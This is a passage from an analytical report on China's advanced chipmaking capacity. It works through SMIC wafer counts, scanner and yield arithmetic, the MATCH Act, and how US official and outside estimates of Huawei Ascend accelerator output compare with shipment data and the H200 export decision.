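Sales figures are a less precise guide. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that China bought $38 billion of equipment from the five companies in 2024, up 66% from 2022. China accounted for 44% of Tokyo Electron's revenue that year and 36% of ASML's and Applied Materials', according to Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025). But revenue figures combine many kinds of machine, and Patel and colleagues say that Japanese toolmakers earned higher margins on rushed Chinese orders, so revenue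 can grow faster than the number of tools sold.

Customs records can also mislead. China records the country where goods were made, while Taiwan records the country it ships them to. Nanos and colleagues found that the servers China reports importing from Taiwan are worth 75 times as much as those Taiwan reports sending to China. A scanner shipped from the Netherlands through a third country could create the same kind of mismatch. The importer's records are therefore the better starting point for a tool count.

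Some widely repeated tool counts are wrong. In 2023 a report circulated that ASML would have 600 DUV machines in China by 2025, but ASML explained that this was a mistranslation of its target for worldwide production capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025* (2023). A reader in that article's discussion thread quoted ASML's China manager as saying that about 1,400 machines were installed in the country, but that total included metrology machines, which measure wafers and do not print patterns on them.

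### Where a tool count goes wrong

Chipmaking tools delivered to China may not be in use yet. When the United States announces new tool controls, Japan and the Netherlands often follow six months later or not at all, and Patel and colleagues say that Chinese companies use the gap to order several years' worth of equipment. CXMT stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024. Counting stockpiled tools as active overstates this year's capacity, while leaving them out understates how far a fab could expand after a ban.

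It can also be hard to tell which fab has a tool. In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed firm. Feith (2026), a former National Security Council official, told the Senate that the department suspended the rule in November after Beijing threatened retaliation. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension until 10 January 2027. Until then, an unlisted subsidiary can buy tools that its parent cannot, and an analyst who searches only for SMIC's name will miss those tools.

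Even when a tool's owner is correctly identified, that doesn't show which process the tool is used for. Patel, Ahmad and Xie wrote that SMIC bought tools for "28 nm" production and used them for 7 nm, which was possible because most of the machines can do both.

Uptime depends on maintenance. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at Chinese fabs to calibrate machines and replace parts, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, and some experts think the advanced tools would stop working within a year without those staff. Chinese fabs have also bought upgrades for their old scanners through secondary channels, which raises capacity without increasing the tool count.

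Domestic scanners have only begun to matter. The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported in 2026 that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started to manufacture immersion machines. The company still depends on Japan for a few essential components, and late deliveries from Chinese suppliers have slowed production, according to Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of domestic immersion DUV lithography machines*. Five such machines would add about 8,000 wafers a month if they matched the 2023 assumptions for ASML's scanners. That estimate is probably too high, since nobody has disclosed the Chinese machines' speed or accuracy.

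Finer processes take more scanner time. SMIC uses quadruple patterning for its tightest layers, in which coating and etching steps turn each printed line into four thinner ones. Further exposures then cut those lines to length. A 7 nm process without EUV takes about 19 masks for this kind of multiple patterning, compared with about 10 for a similar process with EUV, according to Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*. The industry site SemiWiki reports that Chinese researchers have considered using six masks for a single layer of a 5 nm process.

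If SMIC's N+3 process needed 80 exposures instead of 60, the same scanners would handle a quarter fewer wafers. Epoch AI places the Ascend 950 on N+3, so an estimate that reuses N+2's wafer count and yield could be too high on both.

### Estimates of China's advanced capacity

The most detailed public forecast for SMIC comes from Patel and colleagues (September 2025). They put its capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called the forecast conservative.

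| Wafers per month | Immersion scanners needed |
|---|---|
| 45,000 | 28 |
| 60,000 | 37 |
| 80,000 | 50 |

These scanner counts are based on 1,600 wafers per scanner. SMIC already had well over 30 advanced immersion scanners for all its processes in 2023, according to Patel, Ahmad and Xie. Growing from 45,000 to 80,000 wafers would take about 22 more, a third of the minimum number that ASML sold to China in 2024. The forecast is therefore plausible if we consider only scanners.

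In June 2026, AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* took the stricter view that, without good domestic machines, China could expand 7 nm production only through imports that the Dutch government controls. It estimated that China had imported about 180 DUV machines from 2021 to 2024. If even half of those were immersion scanners, they could support about 145,000 wafers a month of 7 nm production, so SMIC might be able to grow for some time by moving machines from older processes. That would reduce the supply of older chips that China's carmakers and electronics firms buy.

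Huawei's own fabs are the largest unknown. According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer, up from almost nothing in 2022. It also set up a toolmaker, SiCarrier, to copy foreign machines. Patel and colleagues cite reporting that the fabs dedicated to Huawei could produce more than SMIC in 2026. If that is true of advanced wafers, China's total would be above 120,000 a month, more than twice the SMIC figure.

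News from 2026 makes that look unlikely so far. In July, 15 AI chip companies were competing for SMIC's limited 7 nm capacity (Liang and Li, 2026, *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*), although Patel and colleagues had expected Huawei's fabs to free up room there for other designers. In August, James (2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*) still described SMIC as China's only 7 nm-class foundry.

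This evidence is indirect, because demand could have outgrown both companies' fabs, and a plant that makes chips only for Huawei isn't a foundry in the usual sense. Feith told the Senate in June that dozens of fabs were reportedly making restricted chips for Huawei and that Washington had not yet blacklisted them. SMIC's licensing of N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong may add capacity. For 2026, 60,000 wafers a month is a reasonable central figure for SMIC but closer to a minimum for China as a whole.

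### Making up for poor yield with more wafers

In 2023 some commentators put SMIC's 7 nm yield at 10%, which would make its wafer count a badly misleading guide to chip output. Patel, Ahmad and Xie called that figure nonsense. They calculated that even at a 50% yield, 30,000 wafers a month could supply more than 10 million working dies a year of the size in Nvidia's H100. At 10%, the same wafers would supply about two million.

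Their 50% yield estimate was itself too high for such a large die. Sources in China had told them that SMIC had about 0.14 defects per cm², which implies a yield of roughly 33% on an 800 mm² die. The gap between capacity and production can be much wider. The plated-wire memory plant in Soviet Armenia made under 5% of its rated output.

The opposing argument is that a state can pay for waste. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2025 that ASML's NXT:1980 scanners can make 7 nm chips, and probably finer ones, if someone ignores or subsidises the poor throughput and yield. In 2023 they estimated that making 5 nm chips without EUV would raise lithography costs by 55–60%. Lithography was only about 30% of the total cost, so the whole process would cost about 20% more, before counting the extra defective chips.

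The number of wafers a fab needs for a given output is inversely proportional to its yield, so halving the yield doubles the wafers needed. The hypothetical fab uses 10,000 wafers a month for AI dies and, at a 32% yield, makes about 1.2 million accelerators a year. At a 16% yield, it would need 20,000 wafers a month to make the same number.

At an assumed price of $10,000 per wafer, the extra 120,000 wafers a year would cost $1.2 billion. That is about 9% of SMIC's yearly revenue at the third-quarter rate of $3.19 billion, which Ma (2026) reports in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*. The wafer cost of each accelerator would rise from about $980 to $1,950. That is bearable for a product like the 910B, which Morgan Stanley assumed would sell for RMB50,000, or about $7,000.

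SMIC could not easily pay the $1.2 billion alone. James reports that SMIC made a net profit of $479 million in the second quarter of 2026, and at that rate the cost would take more than 60% of a year's profit. Huawei or the government would probably have to pay most of it, and both have strong reasons to do so.

Getting more wafers would be harder than paying for them. Producing another 10,000 a month would require about six more immersion scanners and the tools that go with them. SMIC was using 93.7% of its capacity in the second quarter. If its advanced lines were equally busy, a capacity of 60,000 wafers a month would leave room for fewer than 4,000 more. The rest would have to come from capacity used for phone processors and other customers' chips.

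A fab without spare tools can therefore offset a halved yield only if AI dies initially use less than half of its wafers. The hypothetical fab could do this by raising their share from a quarter to a half. If Beijing had already ordered a fab to give 70% of its wafers to AI dies, no subsidy could make up the loss that year.

The case for subsidised waste is therefore fairly strong while AI dies take a small share of advanced wafers, as Patel and colleagues say they do at SMIC, but it weakens as that share grows. Tool controls make poor yield more damaging because they stop the fab from buying more machines to make up for the lost output.

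### This year and four years from now

New tools have little effect on how many accelerators a company will finish this year. A wafer takes five months to become a finished chip, so almost all of the year's wafers come from machines that the fab has already installed. For the hypothetical fab, yield and allocation account for 83% of the variance in the output estimate, and wafer starts account for 15%.

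The uncertainty about wafers grows over several years. Controls might hold China's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month until the end of 2030. If capacity instead keeps growing by a third each year, as in the forecast for SMIC, it would reach 190,000 by then, more than four times as many.

Yield has less room to rise, since a yield of 32% can only about triple before it reaches 100%. Most fabs also improve with practice, and SMIC's scanner model does not by itself mean poor results. TSMC used the original NXT:1980i scanner to expand its 7 nm process to more than 100,000 wafers a month at very high yield, according to Patel, Ahmad and Xie.

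SMIC's own record is less encouraging. The 0.14 defects per cm² that Patel, Ahmad and Xie reported in September 2023 would give a yield of 39% on the 665 mm² Ascend die. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported a yield of nearly 40% for the 910C. Taken at face value, the two figures mean that SMIC made no progress in 17 months. If defect density had fallen by 4% a month, the slowest average rate for any process generation in Leachman's survey, the yield would have reached 63%.

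Both figures are hearsay, and the second may include packaging losses. If it does, the die yield was about 53%, and defects fell by roughly 2% a month. That is still slow. (The 2023 figure also explains how Patel and colleagues could call SMIC's yield good that year and poor in 2025. The same defect density gives about 83% on a 137 mm² phone chip.)

Soviet fabs had poor yields for much longer. CIA reports describe the problem from the 1970s to the late 1980s, in an industry with weak equipment and low production volumes. SMIC makes far more chips, which should help its engineers find faults. But it can't buy some of the tools its rivals use. Each new process also brings new faults, so N+3 may start with a lower yield than N+2 has now.

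A forecast for 2030 should therefore allow for the possibility that yield barely improves. The table compares an optimistic yield range of 40–80% with a wider one of 30–80%, using the earlier error factors for allocation and packaging. All ranges are illustrative.

| Input | Share of variance this year | 2030, yield 40–80% | 2030, yield 30–80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer starts | 15% | 64% | 56% |
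| Allocation | 35% | 20% | 18% |
| Die yield | 48% | 15% | 26% |
| Packaging yield | 2% | 1% | 1% |

Wafer starts matter most in both forecasts for 2030, even if yield stays where it is, but the shift toward them is gradual. From the end of 2025 to 2027, the forecast for SMIC's capacity rises 1.8-fold, while Morgan Stanley's yield forecast rises 2.3-fold, from 30% to 70%. An analyst looking two years ahead should probably give wafer starts and yield about equal attention.

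Feith made a similar distinction about policy when he told the Senate that finished AI chips give China computing power today, while chipmaking equipment lets it produce advanced chips later. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, defended tighter tool controls as a way to preserve America's lead "over the long term" in a statement quoted by Manufacturing Dive.

### The MATCH Act

The think tank was supporting the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, a bill that members of Congress introduced in April 2026. It names SMIC, Hua Hong, Huawei, CXMT and the memory maker YMTC. Washington would by default refuse licences for equipment, spare parts and servicing for all their fabs, subsidiaries and affiliates, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*. American allies would have 150 days to adopt similar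 rules. After that, the United States could apply its own rules to foreign tools that contain American technology, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology*.

The bill addresses several faults in the present tool count. Senator Ricketts, a sponsor, said that Beijing easily bypasses controls on individual companies by using front companies (Office of Senator Ricketts, 2026). If the controls covered every affiliate, knowing which one bought a machine would matter less. The sponsors also want to stop Chinese firms from buying tools for older fabs and moving those tools to advanced ones.

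The argument for the bill rests on the number of tools that Chinese fabs can obtain and keep running. In the scanner formula, which doesn't include yield, a ban on sales limits $S$ and a ban on parts and servicing lowers $u$. Denying SMIC ten scanners would mean about 16,000 fewer wafers a month whether 20% or 60% of its dies work, although it would lose three times as many accelerators at the higher yield.

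Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 22 April, according to Tom's Hardware. By mid-July it was one of three chip bills in a package of amendments to the annual defence bill, according to the Office of Senator Banks (2026). Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that on 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee backed a group of chip export measures for the final defence bill.

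Five days later, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that the law could still slip to the following year. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, considered it too broad and wanted it amended first. The Dutch trade minister was travelling to Washington to oppose it. ASML still earns about a fifth of its revenue in China.

If Congress narrows the bill, it matters a great deal whether the servicing ban survives. A ban on sales alone might take years to limit 7 nm production, because China already has enough immersion scanners to expand if it moves them from older lines. A servicing ban would affect those machines and any in storage. If it cut uptime from 80% to 40%, a fab with capacity for 60,000 wafers a month could process only 30,000, and its output would fall as much as if its yield had halved.

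## Comparing the American estimates of Huawei's output

American officials have given two figures for Huawei's output, the later at least ten times the earlier. They published no yield or wafer count with either figure. Working backwards from the figures shows what yields and wafer counts officials would have had to assume, and some of the estimates can now be checked against a count of Huawei's 2025 shipments.

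### What officials have said

On 19 September 2023 Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, told the House science committee that the United States had no evidence China could make 7 nm chips "at scale" (Shepardson, *US has no evidence Huawei can make advanced smartphones in large volumes*, 2023). Huawei had just started selling the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with an advanced processor that analysts attributed to SMIC. Raimondo was surprised by the phone but did not think it proved that China could keep up with the United States, according to the Washington Examiner's *'Upset' Raimondo reassures Congress that China cannot build advanced chips 'at scale'* (2023).

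She gave no number for "at scale", and the right number depends on the product. With 137 mm² dies and a 70% yield, 2,600 wafers a month are enough for about ten million phone processors a year. With 665 mm² dies and a 30% yield, the same wafers would make only 300,000 Ascend 910Cs a year.

The US government gave its first official number in 2025. Howard Lutnick, Raimondo's successor, had said that China could produce 200,000 AI chips. At a hearing on 12 June, Representative Bill Huizenga asked Under Secretary Kessler whether that was the government's formal figure and whether it covered only Huawei. According to Zafar, Kessler replied that Huawei's Ascend "production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000". He warned Congress not to take too much comfort from the figure, because China was investing heavily to make more.

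Later accounts soon changed that wording. Bloomberg Law reported that Huawei would be able to make "just 200,000", omitting "or below". By December, the Council on Foreign Relations wrote that the Commerce Department had said China would make 200,000 AI chips. This turned an upper limit on Huawei's capacity into a forecast of China's total output, although Huawei accounted for only about half of Chinese vendors' shipments that year.

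The much higher figure emerged in December 2025, in Bloomberg's account of why the White House had approved H200 sales. According to Tom's Hardware, which relayed that account, US officials had concluded that Huawei could produce "a few million" 910Cs in 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains* (2025) attributes its account of the decision to one person familiar with the deliberations. Nobody in the administration has publicly explained how officials reached the number, or how many "a few" is. The calculations below use three million, and sometimes two million as a cautious alternative.

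John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China (2025), disputed the estimate three days after the story appeared. In a letter to Lutnick, he pointed out that the analysis firm TechInsights had found key 910C parts made by TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix. He wrote that it was "far from clear" that China could produce the 910C at scale, or at all, without access to TSMC.

Official statements since then have mostly compared chip quality. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on 18 November, has a chapter on China's AI industry. AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026) reports that the commission found Ascend chips still trail those from Nvidia and AMD. Stan's *US commission says China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) reports that the commission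 called the gap in computing power "substantial" and listed chipmaking, memory, tools and Nvidia's CUDA software as areas where China is behind. Neither news account includes a production figure. The latest public official count appears to be "a few million".

### Estimates from outside government

The best check on the 2025 estimates comes from the market research firm IDC. It counted about 812,000 Huawei AI chips shipped in China that year, according to *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market*, a Reuters story in Khaleej Times. The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market* puts the total market at about four million accelerator cards, 2.2 million of them from Nvidia.

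The Institute for Progress also estimated output for 2026. *AI and the American Dream*, Feith's Senate testimony (Feith, 2026), cites the institute's range of 62,000 to 160,000 "B300-equivalents" from Huawei, compared with 6.89 million from the United States. The B300 is a recent Nvidia accelerator.

| Source | Date of estimate | Year covered | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kessler, Commerce Department | June 2025 | 2025 | 200,000 or fewer | Huawei's capacity to produce Ascends |
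| People familiar with Huawei's plans, cited by the Council on Foreign Relations | 2025 | 2025 | 300,000–400,000 | Huawei's AI chips |
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 2024 | 507,000 | Ascends shipped, mostly 910Bs |
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 2025 | 805,000 | Ascends, including 653,000 910Cs |
| Council on Foreign Relations, median case | December 2025 | 2025 and 2026 | 400,000 and 1 million | Huawei's AI chips |
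| Council on Foreign Relations, high case | December 2025 | 2025 and 2026 | 800,000 and 2 million | Huawei's AI chips |
| Unnamed US officials | December 2025 | 2026 | "A few million" | 910Cs that Huawei could make |
| Institute for Progress, cited by Feith | Cited June 2026 | 2026 | 62,000–160,000 | Computing power in B300-equivalents |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | 2025 and 2026 | 800,000 and 1.5 million | Ascends with parts from any country |
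| IDC, cited by The Decoder | 2026 | 2025 | 812,000 | Huawei chips shipped in China |

Among financial analysts, Bernstein expected 700,000 Ascends in 2025, and Morgan Stanley's revenue forecast implied about 1.17 million 910Bs from SMIC alone.

The Institute for Progress range looks much smaller than the others because it is in B300-equivalents, a larger unit. Epoch AI's specifications make a B300 6.75 times as powerful as an Ascend 950, which has about half the power of an H100. One B300 is therefore worth about 3.4 H100s, and the range becomes roughly 210,000 to 540,000 H100-equivalents. If Huawei made only Ascend 950s, that would be 420,000 to 1.1 million chips.

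Epoch AI's own figure for 2026, 880,000 H100-equivalents, is still well above the top of that range. Most of the difference comes from the 750,000 Ascend 950PRs, which do not use HBM and account for about 375,000 of the total. Without them, Epoch AI's figure would be about 505,000, inside the Institute for Progress range. The institute may have made its forecast before it was clear that Huawei would build so many accelerators with slower memory. Feith cites the institute's analysis of whether to sell China the B30A, another Nvidia chip, a debate that dates from late 2025.

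### Chinese dies and TSMC dies

Kessler's figure of 200,000 and IDC's figure of 812,000 are both for Huawei in the same year. The most likely explanation for the fourfold gap is that Commerce counted only accelerators with Chinese-made dies, while IDC counted every accelerator Huawei sold.

TSMC made more than 2.9 million Ascend dies in 2023 and 2024 for Huawei, which ordered them through a shell company. That is enough to supply nearly everything Huawei sold in the following period. The 805,000 accelerators that Patel and colleagues expected in 2025 contain about 1.46 million dies, assuming those that aren't 910Cs are single-die 910Bs. The 507,000 accelerators from 2024 contain 0.51 to 0.76 million dies, depending on how many were 910Cs. With a packaging yield of 80%, Huawei would have used 2.5 to 2.8 million dies for 2024 and 2025.

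So it is arithmetically possible that SMIC contributed nothing. The Council on Foreign Relations raised this possibility in December 2025, noting that Huawei's chips for 2026 would be less powerful than the 910C. The TechInsights teardown is also consistent with this, although a few samples can't show where hundreds of thousands of other dies came from. Patel and colleagues, however, thought that SMIC was already making dies in volume and that the TSMC stock would last until about the middle of 2026.

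Kessler's figure and IDC's would also both be right if SMIC supplied the dies for 200,000 accelerators in 2025 and the other 605,000 used TSMC dies. These would have needed at most 1.5 million dies, and the die bank still held about two million at the start of the year.

A stricter definition would count only accelerators made entirely in China, including their memory. That would exclude nearly everything Huawei sold, since CXMT had shipped hardly any HBM by September 2025. The estimate of "at or below 200,000" would then be true but barely informative.

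Kessler didn't mention any of these limits in the exchange that Zafar reports. A count of domestic production helps forecast what Huawei can do after the die bank runs out. But a lawmaker who wanted to know how many Ascend chips Chinese AI companies could buy in 2025 would have been misled by a factor of four.

The die bank doesn't help explain the "few million" for 2026. If SMIC supplied dies for 200,000 accelerators in 2025, the leftover TSMC dies would be enough for fewer than 400,000 910Cs.

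### Capacity, shipments and the two-die problem

Kessler's figure was for capacity, while IDC's was for shipments. This makes the two harder to reconcile, because a company can ship more than its capacity only by drawing on stocks. Without the die bank or a large stock of finished accelerators, shipments of 812,000 would prove that the capacity estimate of 200,000 was too low.

For 2026, the distinction between capacity and planned production helps a little to reconcile the estimates. Huawei reportedly planned to make 600,000 910Cs, and officials could reasonably think it was capable of making more. But a company short of accelerators would not normally leave most of its capacity idle, and Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, reports that Huawei admitted at its annual conference in September 2026 that supply couldn't keep up.

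Confusing dies with accelerators could account for a factor of 2.5, because each working 910C takes 2.5 good dies at an 80% packaging yield. If "a few million" originally meant three million dies, Huawei could make 1.2 million 910Cs, still twice the reported plan. If Kessler's 200,000 were dies, they would be enough for only 80,000 910Cs, which is even further from IDC's count.

One of the outside estimates shows this confusion. Patel and colleagues wrote that SMIC would produce "1M 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs" in 2025. Read literally, that is nearly 1.5 million accelerators. But they also estimated that Huawei could have produced 1.175 million accelerators that year if memory hadn't been short, including those with TSMC dies. The 1.5 million makes more sense as a count of dies, which is how the Council on Foreign Relations reads it.

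The Council also says that SemiAnalysis expected only 200,000–300,000 finished chips in 2025. The September analysis gives 805,000 for 2025, and its closest figure to the one the Council cites is 250,000–300,000, for 2026. The Council may have used a different SemiAnalysis publication, but the discrepancy affected its conclusions. It described its high case of 800,000 as double the highest public estimate, although SemiAnalysis had published almost the same number three months earlier.

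### Memory and the "few million"

Each 910C contains eight stacks of HBM, so three million would contain 24 million stacks. At an 80% packaging yield, Huawei would need 30 million stacks to produce that many chips, and even two million 910Cs would require 20 million stacks.

That is far more than the 13 million foreign stacks, most of them nearly used up, plus the two million that Patel and colleagues expected from CXMT in 2026. Officials who knew these numbers could have reached "a few million" only by assuming massive smuggling or relaxed HBM controls, or by leaving memory out of the estimate.

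It seems most likely that they left it out.

The word "capable" fits an estimate of how many logic dies SMIC could make, and Patel and colleagues had published a similar calculation that September. From that analysis, an official could take either 300,000, as what Huawei would make with Chinese HBM, or more than five million, as what the fabs could support.

The officials may also have used "910C" loosely for the whole Ascend line, which would include the 950PR. But Epoch AI cites a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends of all kinds in 2026.

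### What yield can explain

To find the yield and wafers behind an output figure, an analyst can run the production formula backwards. For $A$ accelerators a year, with $k$ dies in each and $N$ candidate dies on a wafer, the fab must start this many wafers a month:

$$W_{\text{AI}} = \frac{k \cdot A}{12 \cdot N \cdot Y_{\text{die}} \cdot Y_{\text{pack}}}$$

If all of Kessler's 200,000 chips are 910Cs, Huawei would need to start 250,000 assemblies at an 80% packaging yield. Those assemblies require 500,000 good dies, two for each. At a 30% die yield, the fab would have to make 1.67 million dies, which takes about 20,800 wafers at 80 dies per wafer. This is only about 1,700 wafer starts a month over a year.

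The table does the same for other figures, assuming SMIC makes all the dies. The last column uses SemiAnalysis's forecasts of SMIC's advanced capacity, 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026.

| Output | Wafers a month at 20% yield | At 30% yield | At 50% yield | Share of capacity at 30% yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 910Cs in 2025 | 2,600 | 1,700 | 1,000 | 4% |
| 805,000 Ascends in 2025, SemiAnalysis mix | 9,500 | 6,300 | 3,800 | 14% |
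| 600,000 910Cs in 2026 | 7,800 | 5,200 | 3,100 | 9% |
| 2 million 910Cs in 2026 | 26,000 | 17,400 | 10,400 | 29% |
| 3 million 910Cs in 2026 | 39,100 | 26,000 | 15,600 | 43% |

A small allocation of wafers to Ascend chips, or a narrow definition of what to count, explains Kessler's figure of 200,000 much more easily than a very low yield does. If SMIC had given Ascend chips a quarter of a 45,000-wafer capacity, the die yield would have to be under 5% to hold output to 200,000, and no published estimate is that low.

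The 4% slightly understates the share of wafers SMIC started, because 45,000 was its capacity at the end of the year. If capacity averaged 30,000 over the relevant months, the share would be 6%. It would be lower if some of the 200,000 chips were single-die 910Bs.

An allocation that small is believable, since Patel and colleagues describe a commercial preference for phone processors. But it would mean that Huawei's domestic output was low partly by choice, and that Beijing could raise it quickly by ordering SMIC to change its priorities. Moolenaar's letter cites a Wall Street Journal report from November 2025 that the Chinese government was already rationing SMIC's capacity to favour Huawei's orders.

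That gives officials at least one good reason to have raised their estimate between June and December. The two figures also cover different years. Going from 200,000 accelerators in 2025 to three million in 2026 is a 15-fold increase. If capacity grew by a third and the die yield rose from 30% to 45%, output would double. The remaining factor of 7.5 would have to come from raising the share of SMIC's wafers allocated to the accelerators from about 4% to 29%.

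Even if the June figure was based on a 20% yield and the December figure on 50%, the two ends of the plausible range, yield would explain only a factor of 2.5 and leave a factor of six unexplained. Yield also cannot account for the gap between Kessler's figure and IDC's. At a 30% yield, making 200,000 accelerators takes about 1,700 wafers a month, and those wafers would produce only 667,000 accelerators even if every die worked.

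Yield matters more for judging whether "a few million" was feasible. Three million 910Cs would take 26% of a 60,000-wafer capacity at a 50% yield, but 65% at a 20% yield. Wafers for 2026 accelerators had to start between August 2025 and July 2026, when capacity was closer to 45,000, so the true shares would be higher, at 35% and 87% respectively. An official with good evidence of a 20% yield should have doubted the figure even before considering memory.

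### Testing SemiAnalysis's larger numbers

By the same arithmetic, the September 2025 analysis's figure of "millions" of dies a month from 20,000 wafers is impossible at any yield. If the figure is annual, any yield above about 10% is enough for two million good dies.

The claim that SMIC's whole advanced capacity could produce "tens of millions" a year also holds only if it refers to dies. At 45,000 wafers a month and a 30% yield, SMIC would get 13 million good dies a year, enough for about 5.2 million 910Cs.

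The forecast of more than five million 910Cs in 2026 is harder to defend. Making that many chips would require 12.5 million good dies. At a 30% yield, that means 43,000 wafers a month, or 72% of SMIC's forecast capacity, but Patel and colleagues say their baseline uses at most 20,000. Using only 20,000 wafers a month would require a 65% yield, which is hard to reconcile with their description of the assumption as "conservative".

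If the five million are dies, the figures are consistent. The required yield drops to 26%, and there would be enough dies for about two million 910Cs. That is about seven times the 300,000 that domestic memory allows, rather than 17 times. Memory would still be the limit, so the main conclusion still holds.

### Which estimates held up

IDC's count makes it possible to score the forecasts for 2025.

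| Estimate for 2025 | Figure | Difference from IDC's 812,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department, read as a total | 200,000 or fewer | At least 75% too low |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans | 300,000–400,000 | 51–63% too low |
| Council on Foreign Relations, median case | 400,000 | 51% too low |
| Bernstein | 700,000 | 14% too low |
| Council on Foreign Relations, high case | 800,000 | 1% too low |
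| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | 1% too low |

SemiAnalysis made the most accurate of the real forecasts, though it published in September, when two thirds of the year was over. Its agreement with IDC's figure is good evidence for its total, because IDC tracks sales while SemiAnalysis worked from dies and memory, so the two probably rest on different information. But the agreement doesn't confirm SemiAnalysis's assumptions about SMIC's yield, because the die bank could have covered almost any shortfall. Errors in yield and in the number of TSMC dies used could also have cancelled out.

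IDC's figure leaves out exports. It also counts accelerators when they ship, so some may have been made in 2024. The press accounts switch between "cards" and "chips" without defining either. If IDC counted each die in a 910C separately, Huawei shipped far fewer than 812,000 accelerators, and the lower estimates are much more plausible.

The Council deliberately exaggerated its high case to show that Huawei would trail Nvidia even under very generous assumptions. The high case turned out to be about right for the number of accelerators but overstated their computing power, because it assumed that all 800,000 would be 910Cs. At Epoch AI's conversion rates, that many 910Cs would be about 640,000 H100-equivalents, a fifth more than Epoch AI's estimate of 530,000 for the actual mix. The Council's argument that Huawei was far behind still holds, because it didn't depend on the lower case.

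Epoch AI's estimate of 800,000 for 2025 isn't an independent success, because Epoch AI published it well after the year ended and gave SemiAnalysis's count a lot of weight.

Kessler's figure can't yet be judged right or wrong if it is read as a limit on domestic production. Testing it would require opening a large sample of 910Cs sold in 2025 and counting how many contain SMIC dies. Raimondo's statement can't be tested at all, because she set no threshold and spoke only about the evidence the government had in September 2023.

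The estimates for 2026 can't be checked until full-year shipment data are available. Epoch AI's 1.5 million matches the Wall Street Journal's report of Huawei's expectations, but half of Epoch AI's total comes from a reported Huawei plan, so the match is weaker support than it looks. SemiAnalysis had predicted that Huawei couldn't make even a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. Excluding chips that use foreign HBM, Epoch AI's estimate is 990,000, which would be barely consistent with that prediction. However, three quarters of those chips are 950PRs, which use a kind of memory that SemiAnalysis had considered unsuitable for leading models.

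Huawei looks very unlikely to produce "a few million" 910Cs. Epoch AI expects about 430,000, and Huawei reportedly planned 600,000. If the figure is instead an estimate of how many chips SMIC's wafers could support with unlimited memory, it may never be tested, because Huawei lacks the memory to make that many.

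## Using the estimate in an export-control decision

Officials deciding on an export control need better yield evidence only if it could change their choice. Two American cases can test whether it would: the sale of Nvidia's H200 accelerators to China, and a congressional plan to tie exports to Chinese production.

### The H200 decision

President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reported that officials had considered options from exporting no AI accelerators to flooding the Chinese market to "overwhelm" Huawei. They settled on allowing the H200 but not Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

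Officials reportedly relied on the beliefs that Huawei could make "a few million" Ascend 910Cs in 2026 and that its CloudMatrix 384 system performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72, which uses Blackwell chips. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, objected that the CloudMatrix uses more than five times as many chips and that total computing power matters more than the performance of a single system.

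His objection distinguishes how well a system performs from how many can be built. Each CloudMatrix contains 384 910Cs, so three million chips would be enough for about 7,800 systems, the 600,000 that Huawei reportedly planned for about 1,560, and 200,000 for about 520. A good test result for one system doesn't show which of these numbers is right.

The administration's case for selling the chips was about market share. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, said that by selling "lagging" chips "you can take market share away from Huawei", according to TTNews' *China Turns Away Nvidia H200 Despite US Export Approval*. Under Secretary Kessler said in a Bureau of Industry and Security press release that controlled sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". On this logic, if Washington underestimated Huawei's production capacity, it would withhold chips that Chinese buyers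 could easily replace and lose the market to Huawei.

That argument holds only if Huawei can make enough chips to replace Nvidia's. In 2025 Nvidia sold about 2.2 million accelerator cards in China and Huawei sold about 812,000, so Huawei would need to make roughly three million a year to match their combined sales. The "few million" figure would be enough, but Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million Ascends for 2026 is half of what is needed.

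An official who checked the memory supply would have rejected "a few million" 910Cs at any yield. For an official who looked only at logic dies, whether to accept that figure could have depended on yield, because 15,600 wafers a month would supply three million 910Cs at a 50% yield but only 1.2 million at 20%.

Officials who rejected the figure might still have approved the sales, either for the revenue or to keep Chinese programmers using Nvidia's software. Moolenaar asked Commerce Secretary Lutnick for a briefing on the evidence by 15 January 2026.

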